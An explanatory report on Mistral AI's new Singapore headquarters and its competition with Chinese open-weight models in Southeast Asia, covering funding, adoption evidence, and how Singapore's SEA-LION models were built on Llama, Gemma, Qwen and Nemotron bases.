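# Mistral's bid against Chinese open-weight models in Southeast Asia

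## What did Mistral open in Singapore, and whom does it face there?

On 20 November 2026, the French company Mistral AI opened an Asia-Pacific headquarters in Singapore. Mistral develops large language models (AI systems that read and write text) and sells tools and services for running them. It became known for its open-weight models. A model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. When a developer publishes the weights, others can run the model on their own machines and modify it.

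Chinese companies publish models in the same way, and organisations in Southeast Asia already use them widely. Ang (2026) reports in *Mistral opens Asia-Pacific headquarters in Singapore, betting on ‘sovereign AI’* that Singapore's national AI research programme built its latest SEA-LION model on Alibaba's Qwen, and that the bank OCBC runs more than 30 internal tools on open models, including DeepSeek's. Mistral therefore has to win customers from products that cost nothing to download. Marjorie Janiewicz, its chief revenue officer, thinks hands-on support will win them over.

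### The office and its staff

Mistral calls the Singapore office an "extended Science Hub", meaning it will do research there as well as sales and customer work. According to Ang, the staff will develop frontier models, which are close to the limit of current AI capabilities, for the region's public sector, high-tech manufacturers and robotics companies. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral AI installe à Singapour son siège Asie-Pacifique, tourné vers l’IA souveraine* (2026) lists the same three fields but describes the work more modestly, as specialised models suited to each country's operating conditions and regulations.

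The modest description fits Mistral's record in Singapore better. Its projects with DSO National Laboratories, the country's defence research laboratory, and HTX, the home affairs ministry's science and technology agency, were among its first model-customisation projects anywhere. In robotics, it can start from a model of its own. *法國獨角獸 Mistral AI 設新加坡為亞太總部 擴編 200 人研發團隊* (方, 2026) reported that Robostral Navigate, which Mistral released in July 2026, steers a robot using a single colour camera.

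The staffing figures in the press look inconsistent, mainly because some cover Singapore and others the whole region. According to Young (2026), in *Mistral AI opens regional HQ in Singapore, seeks to fill 200 roles*, Mistral had around 40 people in Singapore in May 2026, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, was then planning for 100 there by the end of the year. This is presumably the plan that Cher (2026), in *Mistral raises record 3 billion euros in Samsung-led round*, rounded up to a trebling of the Singapore headcount. The newer figure of 200 covers all of Asia-Pacific, with most of those people in Singapore. Although Young's headline refers to 200 roles to fill, the article gives 200 as the total staff Mistral plans to have in the region, including existing employees.

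According to Le Monde Informatique, the planned 200 staff would be more than double the current regional team. If that is right, Mistral had fewer than 100 people in the entire region in November, and Singapore alone had not reached its year-end target with six weeks to go. Most reports give the deadline for the 200 as "by 2027", which could mean the first day of that year or the last. *法国人工智能企业Mistral AI在新加坡设立亚太总部，为政府开发定制AI模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, places the growth within 2027 and gives 200 as a minimum.

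Geoff Soon, Mistral's vice-president of revenue for the region, told Ang that over 70% of the Singapore team are scientists and forward-deployed engineers, who are employed by the supplier but work directly with customers to build and run their systems. He told Young that the team was about 70% "forward deployment capabilities", without separating out the scientists, so the split between people who train models and people who work with customers is unclear. If the share held at 200 staff, Mistral would have about 140 engineers and scientists for the whole of Asia-Pacific. It wants to hire about half of its recruits locally. Soon said the multinational manufacturers that have long operated in Singapore were a source of talent, but conceded that some roles would need people from abroad.

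### Mistral's money and customers

Three researchers founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Mensch came from Google DeepMind, while Guillaume Lample, now chief scientist, and Timothée Lacroix, the chief technology officer, had worked at Meta on its LLaMA language models. Investors put in 105 million euros within weeks. According to IT之家, Mistral raised another 385 million in December 2023, 600 million in June 2024 and 1.7 billion in September 2025, of which the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML supplied 1.3 billion, becoming the largest shareholder with about 11%.

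Mistral's latest funding round, on 8 September 2026, was bigger than all its earlier ones together. The company raised 3 billion euros at a valuation of more than 21 billion, according to its press release in StorageNewsletter's *Mistral Raises €3 Billion to Make Sovereign, Open-Weight AI the Technology Frontier* (2026). Samsung Electronics led the round, with the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund and the investment firm PSG Equity as co-leads. The valuation a year earlier was 11.7 billion, Mealha noted in *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (2026). Deutsche Telekom promised another 100 million euros on 19 November, the day before the Singapore opening, 方 reported.

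These sums are large for Europe but small for the AI industry. Landauro and Howcroft (2026), in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*, put Anthropic's valuation at the time at 965 billion dollars, nearly 40 times Mistral's. Mistral's chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, told them that the company was on track to reach 1 billion dollars of annual recurring revenue (its current rate of repeat income scaled up to a year) by the end of 2026. He said the customer base was growing most in Asia and North America. Mistral counts more than 125 business customers in 20 countries, so its revenue target averages about 8 million dollars a year per customer, which suggests that it depends on large contracts.

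Customers can download Mistral's models, but the company can still charge for cloud-hosted versions and for tools with which a company can train its own model or turn one into an agent, a program that carries out tasks in several steps (Deutscher, 2026, *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*). In August 2026 Mistral wrote that most of its customers run its models inside their own data centres and cloud environments. These customers pay for help and software around the model more than for access to it.

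### What a bank can do with open weights

A bank in Singapore that wants software to summarise loan files could rent a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights and sells access over the internet. Every loan file would then go to the supplier's servers, and the supplier or its government could cut off the bank's access. In June 2026 the United States limited foreign access to two advanced Anthropic models, according to Landauro and Howcroft.

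With an open-weight model, the bank copies the weights onto servers in its own building, and the loan files stay there. It can run the system air-gapped, on machines with no connection to outside networks. The developer may stop releasing new versions but cannot switch off the copy the bank already has. The bank usually does not receive the training data, so it cannot rebuild the model from scratch or check everything that went into it. Many journalists call such models "open source" anyway. The Swiss project Apertus, which Mealha mentions among Europe's smaller contenders, also publishes its training data.

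The model the bank downloads is its base model, the starting point for a model of its own. If it performs poorly on Malay contracts, the bank can use continued pre-training, which means training it further on a large amount of raw text, here Malay legal and financial documents. For the summaries, the bank can use fine-tuning, which teaches the model the task and the house style from a few thousand old loan files, each paired with a good analyst's summary. Either step changes some or all of the weights and produces a derivative model. The bank controls that model, but much of its ability and many of its faults still come from whoever trained the base.

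Suppliers see the bank's old records as the valuable input. When Mistral announced a partnership with the data-platform company Cloudera in September 2026, Cloudera's Abhas Ricky gave past loan decisions as an example of data that no competitor has. Both companies sell tools for training on such data, so they have a commercial interest in rating it highly. Soon told Young that engineers at other technology firms typically only fine-tune models, whereas Mistral's Singapore recruits will help develop them.

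Hosted services charge per million tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, which are often shorter than a word. If the bank processes 1,000 loan files a day at 10,000 tokens each, it uses 10 million tokens a day. At a hypothetical price of one dollar per million, that costs 10 dollars a day. The bank's own servers would cost far more, whether busy or idle. At this volume, the bank would run the model itself for control, and it would save money by doing so only if it used the model much more heavily.

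The other term is "active parameters." Parameters are the model's weights, and many large models use only some of them for each token. Suppose the bank's model has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. At two bytes each, the full set takes 240 gigabytes, and the bank must hold all of it in memory because the next token may need a different part. The model performs roughly two operations per active parameter, so each token takes about 24 billion operations instead of 240 billion. The bank therefore needs enough memory for a 120-billion-parameter model, but its speed and electricity bill are close to those of a 12-billion-parameter one.

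### The Chinese developers, and some American neighbours

A bank choosing a base model this way would have four Chinese developers on its list. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, publishes the Qwen models, which range from ones that fit on a laptop to ones that need a rack of servers. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 with R1, a cheap model that came close to the best American ones in reasoning. Zhipu, a Beijing company with roots in Tsinghua University, makes the GLM models and trades abroad as Z.ai. Moonshot AI, also in Beijing, makes Kimi. Its Kimi K2, released in July 2025, has about 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Mistral's newest model, Mistral Large 4, came out in October 2026 and has 1 trillion parameters in total.

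Zhipu is both a rival to Mistral and a supplier to its customers. In August 2026, Mistral announced in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* that its platform would carry open models by other developers, beginning with Zhipu's GLM-5.2, so a customer can pay Mistral to run a Chinese model.

American companies are also expanding in Singapore, and they want similar staff to Mistral, which will be recruiting there for robotics and customer engineering. *OpenAI, NVIDIA and KPMG among major firms*, from Singapore's Economic Development Board, describes a commitment of 300 million Singapore dollars by OpenAI, with a training programme for forward-deployed engineers and more than 200 technical jobs over the next few years. Nvidia plans a research laboratory for embodied AI, which covers robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

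### What Mistral means by sovereign AI

Mistral markets all of this as sovereign AI, which its Cloudera announcement defines as AI that leaves the customer in control of data, intelligence, computing and operations (Mistral, 2026). For the bank, control of data means that loan files stay within boundaries it has set. Control of intelligence means that it can adapt an open-weight model and own the result. Control of computing means that it can decide in which country and on which machines to train and run the model. Control of operations means that its own staff deploy the system, monitor its performance and improve it from what they learn, without handing that work to an outside platform.

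Nothing in this list concerns where a model comes from. A bank that runs Qwen on its own servers, fine-tunes it and maintains it with its own staff can fairly claim all four kinds of control. Mistral's decision to offer GLM-5.2 under the same label also suggests that control doesn't depend on origin. Yet the term's political appeal rests largely on origin. Ang describes European countries looking for models that tie them to neither American nor Chinese technology, and Bergqvist spoke of keeping access to AI safe from politics. A buyer in Singapore may care about control, origin or both, and the two lead to different purchases.

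Mistral's hosted service also falls short of the definition for some Asian customers. The regional option it launched in August 2026 let them choose between processing in Europe and in the United States. A bank that had to keep its loan files in Singapore would still have needed its own servers or a local host. Mistral does have a partner there, RE:AI, the AI arm of the telecoms group Singtel.

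## How widely are Chinese open models used in Southeast Asia?

Chinese open-weight models are common in Singapore and probably in much of Southeast Asia, but nobody has a reliable figure for their use. If a bank runs Qwen on its own servers, Alibaba cannot see how many employees use it, for what, or for how long. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond DeepSeek* that no central source tracks the spread of open models. Researchers rely on download counts, derivative models, cloud-service traffic and a few users' accounts of what they run. Most of the figures are worldwide totals, and several come from Alibaba or Chinese state media.

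### Downloads

In the third quarter of 2026, users worldwide downloaded Chinese models almost 1.8 billion times from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, and American models 500 million times. Chinese models made up 78% of the two countries' combined total. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published the download counts on 8 November, according to *Los modelos de código abierto ganan terreno en Asia-Pacífico* (2026), an article on the Chinese state news site China.org.cn.

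That percentage leaves out Mistral and every other developer outside the two countries. It also leaves out models with no clear nationality, which are published by individuals and scattered groups and account for about half of all downloads (Hugging Face, 2026). Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads and American developers 15.8%, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Counting only those two countries would raise China's share to 52%.

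Alibaba claims more downloads than Hugging Face has counted. In August 2026 it told Fortune (2026) that its models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from a Chinese government-backed trade body, gives 3 billion as a cumulative total instead. Hugging Face had counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads in 2026, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. CCPIT attributes the difference between its total and Hugging Face's to downloads from other platforms, including China's ModelScope. Ma's *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports a claim by China's industry ministry that all Chinese open models together had more than 10 billion downloads as of July.

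Even an exact count of downloads would be a poor measure of use. A bank may download a model once and use it to serve 30,000 employees, while a programmer's automated test may download the same file every night, adding 365 downloads a year. Small models also dominate the totals. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a short summary of the platform's mid-year report, attributes 83% of all-time downloads to models with fewer than 1 billion parameters. Models of that size typically sort text or help a search engine find documents, so they don't compete with the large models that Mistral wants to install at a bank or a ministry.

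None of these totals separates Southeast Asian users from anyone else.

### Derivative models and the South Korean count

A derivative model is better evidence of use than a download because someone has worked on it. Hugging Face reported on 1 December 2026 that developers had made more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen, on a platform with over 3 million public models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月*, 2026). Alibaba had claimed more than 300,000 in August. Its figure is probably higher because it also counts derivatives on other platforms.

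Both are worldwide counts that can overstate or understate use. Hobbyists often upload one model in several compressed sizes, and each can count as a derivative. But companies keep their best work private. A bank that has fine-tuned Qwen on its loan files is unlikely to publish the result, and a company that runs Qwen unchanged has no derivative to publish.

South Korea has a much better count. Choi Seong-jin, a business professor at Hanyang University, prepared it for the think tank Rockbridge Network Korea, which released it on 16 October 2026. Choi collected the 7,939 generative language models published by 1,993 Korean accounts on Hugging Face and sorted them by the country of the base model (이, 2026, *국내 AI 파생 모델 절반이 중국산…알리바바 '큐원'에 편중*). Of the 1,845 models published from January to August 2026, 49.3% started from a Chinese model, 35.9% from an American one and 14.9% from a Korean one.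 The Chinese share was 1.2% in 2023, 7.2% in 2024 and 22.0% in 2025.

Qwen was the base of 864 models, nearly all of the Chinese share. DeepSeek, which is better known to the Korean public, was the base of only 19. Google's Gemma had 14.7% of the total and Meta's Llama 13.8%, according to *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models* (Moon, 2026). The Chinese, American and Korean shares add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so either hardly any Korean developer started from a Mistral model in 2026, or Choi left other countries' models out.

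The count is useful because it covers a defined group of developers, gives a total for calculating shares, and follows the same group over four years. However, it measures only what developers publish. The headline of Lee (2026), *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*, describes these models as services, but many may never reach a customer. An unnamed industry official told Lee that the rise reflects "lightweight experiments and day-to-day development work".

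Choi's other evidence supports that reading. No Chinese service was among South Korea's ten most-used chatbot apps in July 2026, and Choi found no mention of Chinese models in the public code of 36 major Korean companies, though companies may leave a supplier's name out of code they publish. Moon did find a company using Chinese models commercially. An official there said it mainly ran Qwen and DeepSeek for services with heavy traffic.

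Choi also surveyed 102 small and medium-sized companies and reports that 80.2% gave data leaks as a reason for not using Chinese models, 67.7% the opaque handling of personal data, and 31.3% performance and quality. No whole number of companies out of 102 gives these percentages, but 77, 65 and 30 out of 96 do. Presumably only the companies that avoided Chinese models answered the question, in which case no more than about six of the 102 were using them. So Chinese models could be the base of half the country's new derivatives even though few ordinary companies there knowingly use them.

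Press reports on Southeast Asia give no comparable figure. Ang calls Chinese open-weight models "already widely used" there, but supports this with examples rather than a figure. The Korean percentage would be a bad substitute because Korean developers can choose base models from LG and Kakao, while most Southeast Asian countries have no domestic suppliers of that size. Choi's method would work for Indonesia or Vietnam if someone first identified the local accounts.

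### Traffic and surveys

OpenRouter, an online marketplace through which developers send requests to models from many companies, records how many tokens each model processes. Chinese models accounted for 63% of its tokens from Singapore between January and July 2026, compared with 62% from Japan and 53% from South Korea, according to *Los modelos de código abierto ganan terreno en Asia-Pacífico*.

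Singapore may not be very unusual in this. Yicai Global, a Chinese state-owned business news service, reports in *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th* (2026) that OpenRouter processed 210 trillion tokens worldwide in the week to 22 November, and that the leading Chinese models handled 111 trillion of them, or 53%.

The Singapore percentage has two weaknesses. First, some of the users may not be in Singapore. leonliao's *China AI System #4* cites an earlier OpenRouter study that sorted tokens by the customer's billing region. Singapore accounted for 9.21% of tokens, more than mainland China's 6.01%. Singapore has only about six million people, so much of this traffic probably comes from companies that pay through a Singapore office while their developers work elsewhere, some of them perhaps in China. If the 63% is also based on billing region, it probably includes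 those companies' use outside Singapore.

The other weakness is that tokens measure the amount of text processed, and a few heavy users can account for most of it. Agents sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November 2026, up from 19% a year earlier, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). An agent may call a model many times for one task and reread its own work on each call. A few programmers running agents all day can therefore use more tokens than thousands of people typing questions.

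OpenRouter's customers are also an unusual part of the market, because they can switch models easily and have good reason to look for the cheapest. The figure leaves out companies that contract directly with OpenAI or call Qwen through Alibaba's own cloud. Most importantly, it leaves out companies that run open-weight models on their own servers, which are the users most like Mistral's own customers.

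Website traffic data also don't capture organisations that download a model and run it themselves. Austin Horng-En Wang and Kyle Siler-Evans of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tracked visits from 135 countries to seven American and thirteen Chinese AI chatbot services between April 2024 and May 2025. They acknowledge this limitation, as Conversable Economist (2026) notes.

The consultancy McKinsey found that 46% of the Southeast Asian companies it surveyed had moved from AI pilot projects to wider use, compared with 35% worldwide. The survey, cited by China.org.cn, shows a growing market but not whose models the companies use. Surveys that asked companies this directly could fill the gap.

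### Three users in Singapore

OCBC, one of Singapore's largest banks, runs its open models on its own machines. Donald MacDonald, who heads its data work, told CFOtech Asia that a single contact-centre application would have cost 3 million dollars in fees for a public-cloud model, and that the bank had 30 such applications. He also cited security, and said in Forrester's *OCBC’s Journey To Becoming A Generative AI Pioneer* that the bank could safely improve a tool while people were using it because it ran in a secure environment on the premises. All employees can use two of the bank's assistants, Buddy and OCBC GPT.

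MacDonald also thought that open models catch up with new releases from the big cloud companies in two or three months, and that they were good enough for the bank. 凤凰网 reports a similar estimate from Hugging Face of two to five months. OCBC's use of open models is strong evidence that a large regulated company can depend on them, but weaker evidence for Chinese ones, because Ang mentions DeepSeek as one of several models and doesn't say how many of the 30-odd tools use it. MacDonald's cost argument would also apply to a Mistral model on the same machines.

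ReN3, a much smaller Singapore company, sells AI agents for office work to clients in finance, law and health care. It uses Qwen to process documents and retrieve information. ReN3 says switching to Qwen cut its cost of running models by 40% compared with its previous suppliers and improved quality and response speed by 30% each. Its chief executive, Lemuel Low, says hesitant clients have since put the product into regular use. *Los modelos de código abierto ganan terreno en Asia-Pacífico*, a Chinese state media article, reports ReN3's figures without naming the previous suppliers or the test of quality. Low says local hosting options also helped ReN3 meet rules on where data must stay. Those options could mean ReN3's own servers, a local data centre or Alibaba Cloud's data centres in the region, so it is unclear whether ReN3 relies on Alibaba's cloud.

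The broadest statement about adoption comes from NCS, Singtel's technology services arm, which sells Chinese models and has 15,000 staff across Asia-Pacific. In July 2026 its chief AI officer, Edward Chen, said that Chinese open-weight models had "very good adoption among our clients" and that even government customers were open to using them. Computer Weekly's *NCS* (2026) also reports that NCS has built Qwen into its products, including its assistant NCS GPT, and announced a partnership with Alibaba Cloud at the event where Chen spoke. Chen therefore has a commercial reason to describe demand as strong.

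He is also in a good position to know, because NCS installs such systems for its clients. Its newer products run entirely inside the client's environment, on whatever model the client chooses, so a client can use Qwen without sending data to Alibaba. NCS has not committed to one supplier, and engineers from Mistral and OpenAI appeared at the same forum as Alibaba's.

All three companies are in Singapore, the richest country in the region and the usual base for foreign technology suppliers, so they are weak evidence of what companies in Manila or Hanoi use. The Wire China reported that Alibaba and Huawei were advertising their AI models and their partnerships with Indonesian companies at Jakarta's main airport. The advertisements show that Chinese suppliers are spending money to win customers in Indonesia, but not how many they have won.

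### National models and their bases

Several Southeast Asian countries have their own language models, many of them built on other developers' models. The most relevant example for Mistral is Thailand's Typhoon. SCB 10X, the technology arm of a Thai financial group, made the first version in 2023 by further training Mistral 7B. Within a year it had moved to Meta's Llama 3 and to Qwen, and in 2025 it released versions based on Google's Gemma 3 and then on Qwen3. Mistral lost its place as the base for a leading Thai model when better base models came out, and SCB 10X could switch again just as easily.

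Indonesia's Sahabat-AI comes from the telecoms company Indosat and the ride-hailing and payments group GoTo. Its first models, from November 2024, were derived from Singapore's regional model, SEA-LION, which was then based on Gemma 2 and Llama 3. SEA-LION has since adopted Alibaba's Qwen, so a later Indonesian model built on SEA-LION could have a Chinese base even if its makers never dealt with Alibaba.

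The Malaysian conglomerate YTL launched the ILMU model in 2025 and marketed it as home-grown rather than as a derivative of a named model. In Vietnam, VinAI trained its PhoGPT model from scratch in 2023, so it had full control of the training but also had to pay for all of it. VinAI has since sold its generative AI division to the American chip company Qualcomm.

Governments differ on how much of a national model may be taken from other models. South Korea has put about 200 billion won (151 million dollars) into a programme for home-grown models. According to Moon, the government eliminated Naver Cloud from the programme in 2026 for using components of Qwen. Singapore's current model would not have qualified under that rule.

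### Why users choose them

Price comes up most often. Choi found that leading models cost about 34 times as much per token of output as comparable Chinese ones, but only about four times as much to run through a complete set of tests. A model that needs more tokens for the same job loses part of its price advantage, so the cost of finished work is a better basis for comparison than the price per token.

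Open-weight models also offer control over data, which is why Pieter Stek, who teaches at the Asia School of Business in Kuala Lumpur, recommended them to governments in Fulcrum's *China's Open-Source Revolution in Generative AI*. He mentions Vietnam, which in 2022 required social media companies to store data locally. Models that run on local machines are clearly useful to countries with such rules.

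*China's focus on 'diffusion' and open-source may prove a better AI play* (Ang, 2025) reports two more reasons, from speakers at a conference in Kuala Lumpur in November 2025. Chan Yip Pang, of the investment firm Vertex Ventures, warned that the owner of a closed model can raise its price or change how it behaves, and customers can do nothing about it. He suggested that companies experiment with closed models and move to open ones when they expand. Cynthia Siantar, of the financial AI company Dyna.AI, said that banks need models they can audit. Open weights help because a bank can test a fixed version as often as it likes, even if the training data stays hidden.

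All of these reasons except price apply equally to an open-weight model from Mistral. Qwen's particular attractions, according to Choi, are its range of sizes from very small to very large, its training in 119 languages, and its large stock of development tools. A developer who wants a small model for Indonesian customer messages may find that someone has already published a suitable derivative, with instructions. Each new derivative makes Qwen a little more convenient for the next developer, an advantage that a competitor doesn't automatically gain by releasing a slightly better model.

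The language count includes every language Alibaba used in training, but it doesn't measure how well the model writes each language or understands its speakers.

### Doubts in the region

Stek's main worry is cultural. He writes that Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's account of history and politics, that models trained mostly on English text reflect a Western outlook, and that either kind may misread local customs, religion and social rank. He thinks retraining can solve much of this, citing R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that others trained further to remove its political bias. Training a model on local customs is harder than removing a known bias because it takes text in local languages, and Stek notes that some of the region's languages have little of it online. He wants the region's universities to build up the data and skills.

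Cassandra Goh, chief executive of the banking software company Silverlake, questioned at the Kuala Lumpur conference whether a business using an open model would find enough help when something broke. Most of the panel still preferred open models, but Mistral now hopes to win customers who share Goh's concern.

Dependence on future releases is another concern, because an old copy of Qwen will fall behind if Alibaba stops publishing new versions or changes the terms. The industry official who spoke to Lee considered this a bigger danger than data leaks, and added that Washington or Beijing could restrict the use of certain models. Lee also notes that Alibaba sells cloud computing alongside its models, which could make it harder for developers to leave.

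김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 중국 AI에 내준 안방…한국 이용 제한 현실로*, reported on 3 December that Baidu, Tencent and MiniMax had excluded South Korea from the territory covered by the licences of some open-weight models. The immediate damage is probably small, since fewer than 30 of the 1,845 Korean models in Choi's count can have been built on Chinese models other than Qwen and DeepSeek. If similar terms applied to a bank in Southeast Asia, its current model would keep running on its servers, but the bank might no longer have the legal right to use the next version.

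## How does Singapore's SEA-LION depend on Alibaba's Qwen?

SEA-LION, short for Southeast Asian Languages in One Network, is a family of open-weight models for the region's languages. AI Singapore, a national programme based at the National University of Singapore, develops it with money from the government's National Research Foundation. Singapore committed 70 million Singapore dollars (51 million US dollars) to its national model programme in December 2023, according to TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025).

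AI Singapore no longer builds new SEA-LION language models on Meta's Llama. It replaced Llama with several companies' models, and the newest SEA-LION does not use Qwen. TechNode's headline, the usual account of the change, is therefore only partly right. Ho (2026) repeated that account eight months later in *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market*.

### The base models, version by version

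AI Singapore launched SEA-LION in November 2023, according to AI Singapore's *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges*. It trained the first version from scratch on about a trillion tokens, in sizes of 3 and 7 billion parameters, using a published American design called MPT, Computer Weekly reported. It also built its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens for Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION* explains that it did so because existing tokenizers often centre on English.

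Every later version started from someone else's weights:

| Version | Base models |
|---|---|
| v1 (2023) | None |
| v2 | Meta's Llama 3 8B |
| v3 | Google's Gemma 2 9B; Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 70B |
| v3.5 | The Llama-based v3 models |
| v4 (2025–26) | Google's Gemma 3 4B and 27B; Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL 4B and 8B; the Swiss Apertus 8B |
| v4.5 (May 2026) | Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B; Google's Gemma 4 E2B |
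| v4.8 (September 2026) | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 30B and 120B |

The entries up to v4 come from the project's code repository, AI Singapore's *Southeast Asian Languages in One Network*. SEA-LION adopted Google's models before Alibaba's and still uses both. Meta's models also remain in limited use, because one of the safety filters that AI Singapore released in February 2026 uses a Llama-based SEA-LION model.

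*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), AI Singapore's technical report on the newest SEA-LION models, presents only Nvidia-based ones. When Mistral opened its office in November, Ang described the latest SEA-LION as a Qwen model. That description was therefore about two months out of date.

No version in the table uses a Mistral model. AI Singapore chose Apertus, a much less famous Swiss model, so European origin can't be the obstacle.

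Qwen is nevertheless the most popular base within v4. In August 2026, the download counts on AI Singapore's *SEA-LION v4* page on Hugging Face totaled about 4,800 for Qwen variants, 2,300 for Gemma variants and fewer than 500 for Apertus variants. Hugging Face normally shows downloads over the past month, and these totals are small for a national project, although one download can serve many users.

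### Alibaba's help and publicity

Alibaba announced the Qwen variant on 24 November 2025 in Alibaba Cloud's press release *Alibaba’s Qwen Powers AI Singapore’s latest LLM to Strengthen Multilingual Performance* (2025). Alibaba supplied Qwen3-32B and technical support for "advanced post-training", the stage that teaches a model to answer questions and follow instructions. AI Singapore prepared the regional data, optimised the model and tested it. In the release, Leslie Teo, who heads AI Singapore's product work, called the collaboration "an important milestone".

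Alibaba gained a government-backed example of Qwen in use, which is valuable because it sells cloud services in Singapore. Its announcement called the model "the latest version" of SEA-LION and did not mention the Gemma variant, which may help explain why people came to believe that SEA-LION had switched to Qwen.

Google DeepMind's *SEA-LION v4 is an open multimodal model trained for Southeast Asian languages*, by contrast, presents Gemma 3 27B as the foundation of v4 and leaves out Qwen. Google's cloud engineers also worked with AI Singapore on the training software and made each training step almost twice as fast. For v4.8, AI Singapore lists itself and Nvidia as the organisations behind the models. Alibaba's technical help was apparently normal for the supplier of a free base model.

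### How AI Singapore made the Qwen version of v4

Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B on 36 trillion tokens. AI Singapore downloaded the finished weights and kept the tokenizer and the architecture, which is the arrangement of the model's layers and calculations.

AI Singapore then continued pre-training the model on about 100 billion tokens, according to its model card, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* (2025). The text came from a collection of more than a trillion tokens in Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Filipino, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. In this step, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a document, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the correct token more likely. Alibaba had already trained the model on about 360 times as many tokens as AI Singapore used.

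Training on too much new text can damage what a model already knows. When AI Singapore trained the Gemma variant, it balanced new text against text similar to the original training data, and gave research papers more weight than forum posts. According to Google DeepMind, Gemma had probably already seen the good public text in Indonesian, so training on unseen text helped more than repeating familiar text.

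After training the Qwen variant on raw text, AI Singapore trained it on about 8 million question-and-answer pairs to teach it to respond usefully in the region's languages. The last step was model merging, which combines the weights of two or more models with the same architecture. The simplest form averages them, so a weight of 0.40 in the original model and 0.60 in the retrained one becomes 0.50. Developers use merging to keep a base model's general abilities while adding new ones. The card does not list the models AI Singapore merged or their proportions.

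The repository, by contrast, lists this variant as only a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B, with no continued pre-training. The card is almost certainly right. The card for a compressed copy, AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT-4BIT*, also gives 100 billion tokens, drawn from web pages, code and other sources, and Alibaba's release gives "over 100 billion". Question-and-answer pairs alone could hardly supply that much text, because 8 million pairs would have to average 12,500 tokens each. The repository's table describes each model in only a few words, so it probably mentions just the last main stage of training.

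Some press reports also blur the training stages. Computer Weekly described the 100 billion tokens as "post-training", which normally means the question-and-answer stage, not the earlier training on raw text.

### How v4.5 learned from a larger Qwen

AI Singapore trained its 27-billion-parameter v4.5 model without the raw regional text. The model card, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, describes the training as "solely" distillation and model merging. The student was Qwen3.6-27B, and the teacher was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active.

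This kind of distillation uses the teacher's probabilities as well as its words. For example, after the Malay words "Saya hendak minum" ("I want to drink"), the teacher might give a 45% probability to the word for water as the next token, 25% to coffee and 20% to tea, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning would show the student one correct continuation, such as coffee. In distillation, the training software moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's for the whole list, so the student also learns that tea would have been nearly as good.

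SEA-LION v4.5 is more dependent on Qwen than v4 was. The v4 variant learned from text produced by people and organisations in the region, along with some synthetic data. For v4.5, Alibaba supplied both the starting model and the teacher model, whose predictions of what should come next in each answer were used to train v4.5. AI Singapore contributed the regional instruction data used for the distillation, and so chose the languages and topics.

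Taking both models from the same company is practical because their lists of probabilities are easiest to compare when both cut text into the same tokens, which is usually the case only within one developer's family. AI Singapore did the same with v4.8, using Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra to teach two smaller Nemotron models. But this time it first continued pre-training the students, on 150 billion tokens for the smaller and 33.5 billion for the larger.

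### What SEA-HELM measures

AI Singapore tests its models with SEA-HELM, a benchmark with five pillars. The first covers standard language tasks such as translating, summarising and judging whether a text is positive or negative. The second covers instruction following and conversation. The linguistics pillar tests grammar and implied meaning. The culture pillar tests whether a model can identify what would be appropriate in a local situation, and the safety pillar tests whether it can identify abusive or hateful text. SEA-HELM began with Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, and now also covers Malay and Burmese.

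Native speakers help plan the test data and write or adapt the questions, which avoids the stilted language of machine-translated tests. In the instruction-following task, a correct answer in the wrong language counts as a failure.

To calculate the total, AI Singapore first rescales each result so that random guessing scores 0. On a question with four options, guessing gives 25% correct, so a model that gets 62.5% right is halfway between guessing and a perfect result, and scores 50. According to slides by AI Singapore (2025), the results are then averaged with equal weight for tasks within each skill, skills within each language, and languages within the total. Burmese therefore counts as much as Indonesian, which has many times more speakers.

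AI Singapore runs SEA-HELM and also enters its own models, and it can choose training data with the test's tasks in mind. Comparing a SEA-LION model with its base model doesn't remove this problem, but it does give an upper limit on how much the regional training added on this test.

### How much the regional training adds

*gemma4 SEA*, an outside developer's test project, reproduces the top of the SEA-HELM leaderboard as it stood in April 2026, along with scores for some smaller models:

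| Base model | Unmodified | SEA-LION version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.97 | 43.47 | 10.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.59 | 57.65 | 8.06 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44.62 | 49.86 | 5.24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.74 | 59.84 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 51.58 | 52.18 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.60 | 60.82 | 2.22 |

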